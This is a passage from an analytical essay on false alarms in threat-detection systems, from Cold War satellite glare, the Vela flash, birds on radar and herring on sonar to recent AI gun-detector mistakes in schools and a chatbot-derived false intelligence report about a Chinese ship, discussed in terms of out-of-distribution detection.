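The image exaggerates the problem somewhat. It combines exposures from several hundred seconds, which builds up the light of the nearly stationary clouds and spreads the moving rocket's light over many pixels. The reflection did not cause a false alarm, since the operators were expecting the launch.

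Forden worried that the same glare could appear when nobody expected a launch. A storm front might move at an angle across the edge of the Earth, so that the sun lit one thundercloud after another and the flashes looked like a single moving object. He guessed that SBIRS takes at least one image a second, which should make this confusion less likely because the flashes would have to match a missile's path at many more points. He still thought it unwise to rely on that. He considered overlapping coverage the better protection, since two or more American satellites can usually view the same launch.

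### Gas fires in 1975

The American satellites had also detected infrared light that was too bright and long-lasting to come from a missile. On 18 October 1975 an early-warning satellite over the Indian Ocean registered intense infrared radiation from the western Soviet Union. Arms Control Wonk's *Blinding Satellites* (2004) quotes reports from the time in the trade magazine Aviation Week & Space Technology, which put the radiation at 10 to 1,000 times that of a long-range missile launch, a forest fire or a volcano. Five such incidents followed within weeks, and one lasted more than four hours. On 17 and 18 November two other satellites, in different orbits, had trouble with the infrared sensors they used to find the horizon.

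Officials in the Department of Defense first suspected that Soviet lasers were attacking the satellites. Nobody seems to have taken the light for a missile. The fear of lasers was reasonable, like the suspicion of jamming during the 1967 solar radio burst. Donald Rumsfeld, the new defence secretary, then played down the laser theory, and the Pentagon released background material that linked the radiation to breaks in Soviet gas pipelines, where escaping gas can burn for hours.

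It is less clear how firmly the Pentagon held this view. According to The Space Review's history, the Pentagon decided only that gas fires were a possible cause. In 1984, The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow* reported that a single unusually large pipeline fire was "widely believed" to explain the October event, and that officials attributed later blindings, such as one in late 1982, to reflected sunlight. A fire is a good explanation for a source that stays bright for four hours, but the public accounts don't match each incident to a particular fire, and they leave the trouble with the horizon sensors in November largely unexplained. The Air Force still modified its satellites to resist lasers.

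The people who saw the data knew at once that radiation this bright was strange, and an OOD detector would easily have flagged it too. To attribute it to gas fires, they also had to know about conditions on the ground in the Soviet Union.

### The meteor of 6 June 2002

Satellites also detect small asteroids that explode in the atmosphere. On 6 June 2002, American early-warning satellites recorded a flash over the Mediterranean from an object probably 5 to 10 metres across. SpaceRef's *Near-Earth objects pose threat, general says* gives the explosion's estimated energy as 12 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. Later that year, Brigadier General Simon Worden of US Strategic Command told a House subcommittee that the satellites detected about 30 such bursts a year, although this was one of the largest (Worden, 2002, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*).

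India and Pakistan were then close to war. Worden warned that if the object had arrived a few hours earlier, at the same latitude, it could have exploded over one of them. The timing is plausible, since the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour and northern Pakistan lies about 55 degrees east of the central Mediterranean. To his knowledge, neither country had sensors that could distinguish an asteroid from a nuclear explosion, and he feared the resulting panic could have started a nuclear war.

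How either government would have reacted is speculation. Worden was also arguing for more attention to asteroids, and he said he was speaking as a scientist, not for the Department of Defense. But his point about sensors doesn't depend on the scenario. These bursts were a familiar, harmless input for the American system, while a country without suitable satellites would have had only the flash, the shock wave and the political situation to go on.

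The United States could have told them, but not quickly. Details of the satellites' performance are secret, and Worden said data on asteroid strikes took several weeks to reach scientists. He proposed adding a small group, probably fewer than ten people, to the existing warning centres to identify such events and tell other countries promptly.

### The Vela double flash of 22 September 1979

Just before 01:00 UTC on 22 September 1979, the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests, and a nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash.

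Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, describe how the double flash arises. The first flash brightens as the fireball grows, then fades as its surface cools. That surface is a shock wave, still opaque, which hides the hotter gas inside. As the shock wave expands and cools further, it becomes transparent, and light from the interior raises the brightness to a second peak. The second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 per cent of the energy. Wright and De Geer argue that a natural process might match the brightness or the timing of such a signal, but not both.

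On 22 September the light reached its minimum after 5 milliseconds and its second peak after 53. Analysts can estimate an explosion's energy from such timings, and three separate estimates roughly agreed.

The White House science office appointed a panel of eight scientists, led by the MIT professor Jack Ruina, to assess the evidence. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". Its main reason was that the readings from the satellite's two light sensors, one more sensitive than the other, were inconsistent. For a distant source, a given reading on one sensor should always come with the same reading on the other. The panel plotted the two sets of readings against each other and compared the result with plots from 12 earlier explosions. The first flash fitted the earlier pattern but the second did not, which suggested that the light came from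 something close to the satellite.

The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had hit Vela 6911 and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. It placed the event in the Vela "zoo", a hundred or so unexplained signals from these satellites.

Wright and De Geer (2017) dispute this. They point out that in confirmed explosions the two sensors' readings also drift apart late in the second flash, typically after about 100 milliseconds. This happened in a French test on 17 July 1974. The panel's plot cut off the 12 earlier explosions at the point where this drift began, so the comparison left out the behaviour that made the 1979 signal seem odd. The 1979 drift is still unusual because it began earlier. Wright and De Geer attribute this to the satellite's age and say that later tests of its systems also showed abnormal behaviour.

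They also find the collision unlikely. Solar panels covered most of the satellite's surface, so an impact would probably have thrown much of the debris away from the sensors' field of view. The expert panel had offered no model of how the debris could produce the recorded signal. In a companion paper, the same two researchers present evidence from radioactive material and underwater sound that they believe points to a nuclear test.

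The strongest argument against the nuclear explanation is that no other satellite recorded the flash. Two more Vela satellites were working at the time, and two DSP satellites with light sensors covered part of the area. Cloud or gaps in coverage could explain the lack of other detections, and Wright and De Geer say that analysts never considered it a serious problem for that explanation. Some of the original data remain secret, so outsiders cannot fully model the signal.

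On the published evidence, a nuclear test looks more likely than a meteoroid. If Wright and De Geer are right, the expert panel dismissed a real nuclear explosion as a harmless accident that nobody had foreseen. The "zoo" was not an explanation, because its members had nothing in common except that nobody could account for them. People could make a similar mistake with an OOD detector. A detector calibrated on the 12 earlier explosions might well have rightly flagged the second flash as unfamiliar, but the flag would not have shown whether the event or the ageing sensor was the cause.

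## Birds, balloons and fish taken for aircraft, drones and submarines

Radar operators had a "zoo" of unexplained signals decades before the Vela satellites did, and many of those signals came from birds. In *Watching Migration by Radar*, Lack dates the first definite identification to spring 1940, when an experimental set at Christchurch, on the south coast of England, detected gulls. Other British sets reported unidentified echoes over the following year. In September 1941 the biologist George Varley compared the echoes on a working radar at Dover with what he could see over the water, and found that they came from individual gannets. Army researchers described this in a secret report the next spring, but Lack and Varley could not publish it until after the war, in *Detection of Birds by Radar* (1945).

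The Dover radar used waves 10 centimetres long, while older coastal sets used 150. Anything much smaller than the wavelength reflects very little, so the older sets missed all but the largest birds. Engineers had wanted to detect smaller objects, but the new equipment also picked up sea-birds, which became what Lack calls "a serious operational nuisance".

Even after it was known that radar could detect birds, people did not always recognise their echoes. Later in the war, German V-1 flying bombs kept disturbing a big starling roost, and the birds' echoes caused a scare that Germany had invented a new form of jamming. In the decade after the war, much more powerful radars in Britain and the United States regularly plotted whole migrations. Their operators did not know this, and the scientists who investigated attributed the echoes, which they called "angels", to an unidentified weather phenomenon.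 Sutter, at Zurich airport, and Harper, in England, showed that the angels were migrating birds about 12 years after Lack and Varley's paper was published. Wartime radars had usually detected only large birds, which may be why so few people thought of songbirds.

### Geese on the Distant Early Warning Line

The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line was a chain of radars that the United States built across Alaska and northern Canada in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers. *The close calls* (Marshall and Toma, 2012) recounts a popular story that a flock of Canada geese set off the radars and people mistook them for a bomber attack. It gives the decade but no exact date, place or source. The preceding paragraph cites Paul Bracken's book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, which may be the story's source.

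The evidence that birds caused trouble for the line in general is much better. *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) is a retrospective co-written by F. Robert Naka, who designed the line's automatic alarms. The main radars stood about 100 nautical miles apart, and over rough ground an aircraft flying below about 2,000 feet could pass undetected midway between them. To close the gap, engineers installed 60 "Flutter" radars, each with a transmitter at one site and a receiver at another.

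The designers expected birds. They planned to remove them by Doppler shift. When the transmitter and receiver are in different places, the shift depends on how fast the whole path from transmitter to object to receiver is changing. For an object crossing the line between the two sites at a right angle, it is

f = (v × y / λ) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂)

where v is the object's speed, y its distance from the line, λ the wavelength, and r₁ and r₂ its distances from the two sites.

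With a wavelength of 0.75 metres and sites 30 miles apart, an aircraft crossing the midpoint of the line between them at 400 miles an hour and 5,000 feet produces a Doppler shift of about 150 hertz when it is five miles from the line. A goose at 40 miles an hour produces about 15 hertz at the same distance, so a filter that blocks low frequencies removes the goose and keeps the aircraft. But half a mile from the line the aircraft produces only 16 hertz, almost the same as the goose at five miles, and on the line both shifts fall to zero. The designers therefore angled the antennas away from the line, towards regions where fast and slow objects produce different shifts.

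Naka and Ward report that birds and bush pilots caused many false alarms despite the filter, and that the Flutter radars went out of service after a few years. They do not explain why the filter let the birds through, although the overlap near the line is an obvious possible cause. The same radars may also have caused most of the 9,750 alarms that Wainstein and colleagues reported from the 1958 test.

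The line's main search radars had a separate alarm, which Naka adjusted to give one false alarm a day. Each radar made about 1.7 million decisions a day, so the allowed probability of a false alarm was about 6 in 10 million per decision. The calculation covered only noise inside the receiver, so a radar that met this target could still sound false alarms all day when geese flew over.

In The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Memory Project*, a veteran who worked with radar recalls geese causing a red alert. The veteran tracked a growing number of echoes at about 65 miles an hour, too slow for any bomber, while Western Air Command declared the alert. At daybreak the veteran took binoculars outside and saw "flocks and flocks of geese". This probably happened before the DEW Line existed, because Canada disbanded Western Air Command in 1947. The account is one person's memory, told long afterwards, but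 unlike the DEW Line story, it has a witness and a plausible speed.

Bombers may also have taken off because of unexplained radar echoes. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, written during a dispute with Moscow over American bomber alerts, states that no bomber had ever reached its "Fail Safe" turn-back point in a scramble caused by "unidentifiable radar blips". This does not rule out such scrambles, and the article does not identify the blips.

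So birds certainly set off DEW Line radars, probably often. Whether anyone took a flock of geese for a Soviet attack is unproven.

### Swans over Turkey in November 1956

The swans are part of a longer story about the Suez Crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt while Soviet troops were crushing a revolt in Hungary. Alan Phillips included an early version in a list of nuclear mishaps he wrote in about 1998 for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. He writes that on the night of 5 November, the US military headquarters in Europe received four reports: unidentified aircraft over Turkey (the swans), 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes.

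Phillips gives each report an innocent explanation. The aircraft over Turkey were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the Canberra had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a routine exercise. He cites no document for these explanations and says only that he followed Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* where accounts of his cases disagreed.

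Later accounts moved the events to North America. The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age* describes NORAD receiving the warnings, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A series of misinterpretations* describes NORAD almost triggering the strikes. NORAD did not exist until September 1957. In 1956, Continental Air Defense Command was responsible for American air defence. Eisenhower agreed to raise its alert during the crisis, according to *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026).

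Maloney, working from newly declassified American records, contradicts Phillips on the Canberra, writing that it "was, in fact, shot down". If he is right, at least one of the four reassuring explanations is wrong. His account of the days around 5 November does not mention swans, but it shows that many alarming air reports were circulating. British air defences on Cyprus tracked a large unidentified jet that they took to be Soviet, and Prime Minister Anthony Eden told Eisenhower that two "unmistakably Russian" planes had attacked British air facilities.

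In that atmosphere, somebody could easily have reported a flock of swans over Turkey as aircraft. But without a radar log, message or witness to confirm it, the swan story is weaker evidence than Varley's gannets or Naka's filter.

### Alerts since 2022

Recent cases are much easier to check, because governments now announce many alerts while they are still in progress.

On 26 December 2022 five North Korean drones flew into South Korea, whose forces fired about 100 rounds without bringing any down. The next day the South Korean military took a flock of birds near Ganghwa, an island north-west of Seoul, for another possible drone and sent up fighters and attack helicopters. Local authorities texted a warning to residents.

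At least 19 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. On 13 September, Polish radar showed what looked like more drones coming from the direction of Ukraine. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the military sent up jets and that Lublin airport closed during an alert of about two hours. The aircraft found nothing, and the military said the weather might have produced the readings, but did not say what sort of weather. Rain returns radar echoes, and a layer of warm air can bend a radar beam down to the ground, so that hills and buildings appear as objects in the sky.

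MiGFlug's *Poland Scrambled an Mi-24 Over Belarus. It Was Birds* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells jet flights, describes a false alarm on 6 September 2026. Controllers closed airspace east of Lublin to civil traffic at 12:45. By the time the military announced at 13:15 that an object had apparently crossed from Belarus, an Mi-24 attack helicopter was on its way to look. It also said that the cause might be a weather effect, and that Russia's long-range bombers had shown no recent activity connected with strikes on Ukraine. At 14:17 the military reported "a large flock of birds". A helicopter was a sensible choice because fast jets are poor at finding small, slow objects.

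A week later the same thing happened in Lithuania. Lrytas' *Oro pavojus* (2026) reports that the first sign of an unidentified object came at 12:56 on 13 September. Three minutes later the authorities issued a "yellow" warning, which means an attack is likely but has not begun, for Vilnius and nearby districts. They told residents to choose a place to shelter. NATO fighters went to check and found a flock of birds. The authorities lifted the alert at 13:37, according to Daily Baltic's *Fighters identify radar contacts as flock of birds in Lithuania* (2026). The country's crisis centre explained that in the first radar data "the signatures of birds and unmanned aircraft can be similar".

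Before dawn that same Sunday, Lithuanian radar had tracked another object moving towards the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, probably after entering from Belarus. The head of the crisis centre thought it could have been a drone. Two drones had flown into Lithuania in May. In June the military had warned the Vilnius region about a radar contact with features typical of a drone, which the crisis centre later identified as a weather balloon.

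NATO jets took to the air over Lithuania again in the first weekend of October. *Gervės ar dronai?* (kl.lt, 2026) noted that cranes, which have wingspans of more than two metres, were migrating at the time and could cause confusion, but it did not establish that they caused the alert. Lithuania was starting to install a new system to help distinguish drones from other flying objects.

Several of these alarms came within days of a real incursion. Officers who have just missed a drone are probably more likely to believe the next contact is real. Birds may also have set off these radars just as often before, and the military may have dealt with those contacts quietly. According to MiGFlug, such a contact in Poland would have been dismissed as a glitch a year earlier. We therefore cannot tell from published cases how often radars misidentify flocks of birds.

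### Why a flock resembles a drone

An object's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects radar, expressed as the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. Naka and Ward put the head-on cross-section of a B-29 bomber at 14 decibels above one square metre, or about 25 square metres. A large bird and a small quadcopter each have a cross-section of roughly 0.01 square metres, although the figure varies a good deal with angle and wavelength.

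A radar's detection range grows only with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out on its way back. A DEW Line radar that could detect a B-29 at 70 nautical miles could therefore detect a single large bird at about 10. A flock of 100 such birds reflects about 100 times as much, so the radar could detect it at about 31 nautical miles.

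A radar beam 1.5 degrees wide covers about 1.3 kilometres at a range of 50 kilometres, so a whole flock can fit inside it and produce one echo rather than a separate dot for each bird. Lack found that he could not distinguish single birds from small flocks on a radar display, or one species from another. The spread of drones has made birds more troublesome. To detect a quadcopter at the distance where it once detected a B-29, a radar must be about 2,500 times as sensitive, and it will then detect geese at that distance too.

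Migrating flocks also fly at the same heights as most drones, anywhere from treetop height to a few thousand metres. Cranes cruise at perhaps 50 to 80 kilometres an hour, which a quadcopter can match. The Shahed attack drone, which Russia uses against Ukraine, is faster, at about 180 kilometres an hour. But a single Doppler reading measures only how fast an object is moving towards or away from the radar, so a Shahed flying at 70 degrees to the line of sight registers as approaching at only 62 kilometres an hour. The radar can work out the true speed by following the object over several sweeps, but this takes time and a steady track.

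Birds and drones are easier to tell apart by their moving parts. Wikipedia's *Radar ornithology* notes that Doppler weather radars can measure the speed of a bird's flapping, which sometimes helps identify the species. A drone's rotor moves much faster than a wing. Suppose a blade is 12 centimetres long and turns 100 times a second, so its tip moves at about 75 metres a second. On a radar with a three-centimetre wavelength, this spreads the echo by as much as 5,000 hertz on either side of the Doppler shift from the drone's body. A wing moving at five metres a second spreads it by only about 330 hertz, and a crane beats its wings two or three times a second. Researchers have trained classifiers to tell the two patterns apart.

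A search radar illuminates each object only briefly, for about 42 milliseconds per turn if its antenna turns six times a minute with a beam 1.5 degrees wide. A two-bladed rotor sends a blade past about eight times in that interval, while a crane completes only about a tenth of a wingbeat. The radar might therefore confirm a rotor, but it could not confirm a wing without pointing at the object for longer, and a balloon has neither. Failing to detect a rotor is little evidence that the object has none, because plastic blades reflect weakly and their echo is lost in noise at long range.

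A warning centre could use the time of day, season and weather to predict when its screens will fill with birds. Lack found that night departures from eastern England peaked over the sea between 21:00 and 22:00, that morning departures were usually densest about an hour after sunrise, and that spring departures were heaviest on warm days with clear skies and light winds. But an attacker can fly on the same nights, and a forecast of heavy migration does not show whether a particular echo is a bird.

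All radar engineers know about birds now, more than 80 years after Varley looked out from Dover. In most of these cases, the harmless inputs overlap with those from real threats, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would usually score a flock like the one near Vilnius as familiar. Poland and Lithuania settled the matter by deferring judgement and sending an aircraft to look.

### NORAD's speed filter

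Radars that watch for aircraft usually discard slow objects, as the Flutter radar did. This setting, which engineers call a velocity gate, removes birds, road traffic and a good deal of weather before an operator sees them, so the radar's specification in effect classes slow objects as harmless.

In early 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across North America before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded NORAD, acknowledged that his command had not detected earlier Chinese balloons. NORAD then adjusted its velocity gates so that smaller and slower objects would appear on its screens.

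American fighters shot down one object off northern Alaska on 10 February, another over Canada's Yukon territory on 11 February and a third over Lake Huron on 12 February. Jets also investigated a radar contact over Montana on 11 February and found nothing, although officials later connected it with the Lake Huron object.

President Biden said on 16 February that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions. He said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, and that people were noticing more of them partly because of the radar changes. An amateur group, the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, had lost contact with a small silver balloon near the Alaskan coast on 10 February, and the forecast winds would have carried it over Yukon the next day. This suggests the balloon was one of the three objects,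 but search teams gave up without finding wreckage that could confirm it.

Balloons were already common before NORAD opened the gate. Weather services alone release well over a thousand a day worldwide, but the gate had kept most slow objects off NORAD's screens. When NORAD opened it, staff began seeing familiar objects that they had little experience of recognising on radar.

An OOD detector might have done better with these balloons than with birds. If engineers had calibrated it on tracks that the old gate had let through, those tracks would have included few balloons or none, so the detector could have flagged the new ones as unfamiliar. The flag would have been correct, but it would not have distinguished a hobbyist's balloon from a Chinese one. It would still have given the crews a reason to hold fire while they found out more, which was easier with a drifting balloon than with a missile.

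### The balloon near El Paso

In February 2026 someone near El Paso, Texas, apparently fired a laser weapon at a party balloon. Late on 10 February the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the airspace over the city closed for ten days but reopened it within hours. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

Officials have given at least three accounts of what happened. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that the government had dealt with an incursion by a Mexican cartel's drone. *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing* (Crellin, 2026) reports that unnamed government and airline officials said the FAA was worried that a military anti-drone laser might endanger aircraft. They said it stopped flights because the Army had gone ahead without its approval, before a meeting on the matter planned for 20 February.

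In a third account, an unnamed American official told NPR that the Pentagon had allowed Customs and Border Protection to use the laser on a suspected cartel drone (Michigan Public, *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026). The official said the agency had hit the object earlier that week, and that it now appeared to have been a balloon made of mylar, a shiny metal-coated plastic.

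The last two accounts can both be true if the agency fired the Army's laser and the FAA acted because of it. Duffy's account is hard to reconcile with either. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said his explanation was "not what we in Congress have been told", and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said she had no information about drones at the border. The claim that the object was a balloon still depends on one anonymous source, and nobody has said which sensor detected it or how the crew decided it was a drone.

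The mistake would be understandable. A metal-coated sphere 45 centimetres across has a radar cross-section of about 0.16 square metres, well above a small quadcopter's. The crew also had reason to expect drones. Steven Willoughby of the Department of Homeland Security counted more than 27,000 within 500 metres of the border in the second half of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. Party balloons are foreseeable in American skies, but drifting with the wind does not reliably distinguish them from drones, which can also drift.

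### Herring and the Swedish submarine hunts

Sonar has the same difficulty. Sweden had good reason to listen for Soviet submarines after one ran aground near its naval base at Karlskrona in October 1981. A year later the Swedish navy spent weeks hunting for others in Hårsfjärden, a bay near Stockholm, and dropped depth charges without bringing anything to the surface. The hunts continued into the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

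Some of the evidence came from underwater microphones, which repeatedly picked up a crackling noise like frying bacon. The navy called it the "typical sound" and attributed it to submarines. In 1996 the navy let two civilian scientists, Magnus Wahlberg and Håkan Westerberg, listen to the recordings, and they suspected herring. A herring has a duct that runs from its swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that keeps it afloat, to an opening near the anus. Gas escaping through the opening makes a rapid series of pulses. Wahlberg and Westerberg recorded herring doing this and found that the pulses resembled the navy's sound.

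Ben Wilson, Robert Batty and Lawrence Dill reported similar noises from captive herring in 2003. The noises came in bursts of up to about seven seconds, mostly at night. In Atlantic herring, the species found off Sweden, video showed bubbles leaving the fish as the sound occurred. The explanation is convincing for this type of sound because two separate groups reached it. It does not account for the sightings and other traces that the navy collected, and it does not rule out a submarine. The Swedish armed forces attributed some other noises to swimming mink.

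The herring seem to have been an unlisted input, unlike birds on radar. Sonar crews knew that fish and other animals make noise, but biologists had not described how herring made this sound. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might have flagged it the first time a microphone picked it up. By the 1990s, however, the navy had a collection of such recordings labelled as submarines. A detector trained on that collection would have treated the sound as familiar and confidently reported a submarine.

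## AI detectors in service: what they have mistaken for threats

The false alarms of the Cold War came from equipment that followed rules engineers had written, or from people watching screens and listening to microphones. Detectors that learn from examples are now in service too. The best public record of their mistakes comes from American schools, where companies sell software that searches security-camera pictures for guns. Schools answer to parents, courts and state inspectors, so far more becomes public about these mistakes than about those of military systems. As in missile warning, the software watches constantly for something that almost never happens, and a false alarm can bring an armed response.

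### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Omnilert, a Virginia company, makes a program that examines pictures from a school's existing cameras. The program estimates how likely it is that an object is a firearm (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). Alerts above a set threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who decide whether to forward them. Baltimore County, Maryland, had connected all its schools by spring 2024. Its own safety officers recheck every forwarded alert and either validate it, which brings in the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff get the same alerts, but only "for awareness purposes" (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025).

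On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice and had been eating a packet of Doritos. Omnilert's program flagged him as holding a gun, its monitoring staff confirmed the picture, and the alert reached the district at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, three safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police handcuffed and searched the four students. The students' lawsuit, filed in November 2026 and summarised in Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026), alleges that six police cars surrounded them and that many of the officers had drawn their guns.

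Two sets of human reviewers examined the alert and reached opposite conclusions. Omnilert's spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, that the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it made it resemble a gun, and that most people would still see the resemblance even if they knew it wasn't one. Police showed Allen the picture, which he said "looked like a bag of chips". The company and the district maintained that the technology had worked as intended.

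Maryland's Inspector General for Education also investigated. According to The Banner, the inspector general found that the program had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip, rather than to the packet itself. Matthews adds that the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective surface. These explanations are compatible but hard to check, because a trained network contains no written rule that defines a gun. When the moon set off the Thule radar, RCA's engineers could trace the cause and change how the receivers worked. Omnilert could retrain its network on pictures of crisp packets, but only further testing would show whether that had fixed the general problem or only this case.

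The packet was an overlapping input. Students hold small shiny objects all day, so an OOD detector would probably not have flagged the picture as unfamiliar. The program's confidence also seems to have been high, since the lawsuit alleges that it gave a 90 per cent probability of a firearm. Nine in ten alerts with that score would involve real guns only if guns were as common at schools as they are in training images.

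Deferral to the district's safety officers worked, and they cancelled the alert in two minutes. But it had already gone to 15 people, ten of them in the police department, who could not have known that it was about to be cancelled. The principal opened the link on a phone and enlarged the picture, which the investigators found could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. She told them she had tried to reach safety staff before she noticed the message, while the lawsuit alleges that she took no steps to verify the alert. If Podvig is right, the computer's report in the Soviet alarm of 1983 also went up the chain of command before Petrov's opinion of it.

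Nearby Charles County uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, the district's head of security, told The Banner that it had seen no false positives. He also described contacting parents after the system flagged children playing with toy weapons, so he evidently doesn't count toy weapons as false positives.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the alert, reasoning that the software considers only objects. Allen is Black, and his grandfather was not persuaded. The reasoning is incomplete, because a network can make more mistakes about some people than about others without ever receiving their race as an input. Comparing error rates between groups would show whether this software does.

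### A clarinet in Florida

Seven weeks later, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student with a clarinet in a corridor at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) dates the alert to 9 December. Police received a report of a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle", and the school went into lockdown. An officer searched the classrooms but found nobody. Dispatchers then looked at the picture more closely and told him that the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student, who had the clarinet with him, hiding with others in the band room. The student was dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day.

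This was also an overlapping input, and a more convincing one than the crisp packet. The camouflage, the posture and a long dark object pointing down a corridor all fitted a gunman. A clarinet is about 66 centimetres long, shorter than most rifles, but a single picture gives no direct measure of size. People who knew about the dress-up day would have had good reason to doubt the alert, but a reviewer at a company that watches schools in 48 states was unlikely to know about it.

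Trained employees at ZeroEyes check each alert before sending it, and they approved this one. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post (*A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, 2025). He added that school and police officials want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". In a letter, the principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

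Alaimo's position makes sense if a false alarm does little harm. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network disputed that premise, pointing to the danger when armed police arrive expecting a gunman and the risk that staff stop taking alarms seriously. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union doubted that human review protects much, because a reviewer with seconds to decide will lean towards accepting a computer's gun alert. A single incident cannot test this prediction of automation bias, but the dispatchers' second look suggests that people could see the clarinet in the picture once they had more time.

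Missing a real gun is worse than raising a false alarm. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate in a school equipped with Omnilert. According to The Washington Post, he was too far from the cameras for the system to detect his weapon. Raising the alert threshold to avoid false alarms over clarinets and crisps would make misses like this more likely.

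### Error rates

Vendors publicise their successes. ZeroEyes, for example, says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but that figure means little without the number of alerts it raised. Public bodies have published little. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school systems used AI to analyse camera images and six more were considering it. It warned that no available system is completely accurate and that a person must verify every alert. It left technical assessment to a final report, which the law required by 1 December 2026.

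The inspector general's report on Baltimore County comes closest to giving an official error rate. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software first flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. Fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags therefore led to such a call.

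In their lawsuit, the students use the second figure to claim that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false. Matthews rightly objects that some alerts involved replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. Most schools would want to know about a replica that a student carries openly, even if nobody calls the police. The true share of false alarms is therefore lower than the students claim, but the size of the difference is unknown because the published accounts don't break down the alerts by what the object turned out to be.

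The Banner reports that the district's staff received thousands of alerts. If that means at least 2,000, and if the 96 per cent applies to the same period, the software flagged at least 50,000 objects, or nearly 70 a day. Across 7,000 cameras, that is at least one flag per camera every three or four months. A single camera that erred this rarely would seem reliable, but the district has a problem because it runs thousands of them and hardly ever has a gun to find.

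None of this could be worked out from news reports. If the principal had noticed the cancellation, journalists would never have heard about the Kenwood alert, just as they never heard about thousands of others. The reported cases are the ones in which police turned up, so readers can learn a good deal from them about how a false alarm gets through, but almost nothing about how often the software raises one. The reports also leave out every umbrella, phone and trombone that the software correctly ignored. Without a count of those, nobody can calculate the false alarm rate in the strict sense, which is the share of harmless inputs that a detector reports as threats.

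Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania agreed to help train a weapons detector from CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. The detector uses small sensors near the entrances, rather than cameras, to measure how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school had switched it off by November 2026 because it kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95 per cent accuracy, but the superintendent said it was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a test site and blamed "environmental challenges".

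The designers of a weapons detector for schools must have known about water bottles. But bottles and weapons overlap in what the detector measures, and months of extra training data from a school that used it did not separate the two. If the target meant clearing 95 of every 100 unarmed people, a detector that met it would still raise 75 false alarms each morning at a school of 1,500 students.

### The Chinese ship

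The most dangerous reported case so far involved a chatbot. In spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen of CNN (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026, reproduced by nuclear-news). Four sources told them that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

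Just before the operation, officials looked into where the report had come from. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which officers are used to trusting, and sent it out. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

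The account rests on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN also could not find out what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used, so it is hard to say what kind of failure this was. If the cargo had both civilian and nuclear uses, as certain metals and pumps do, it was an overlapping input that might also have misled a careful human analyst. If the chatbot invented the identification, it made an error on an ordinary input.

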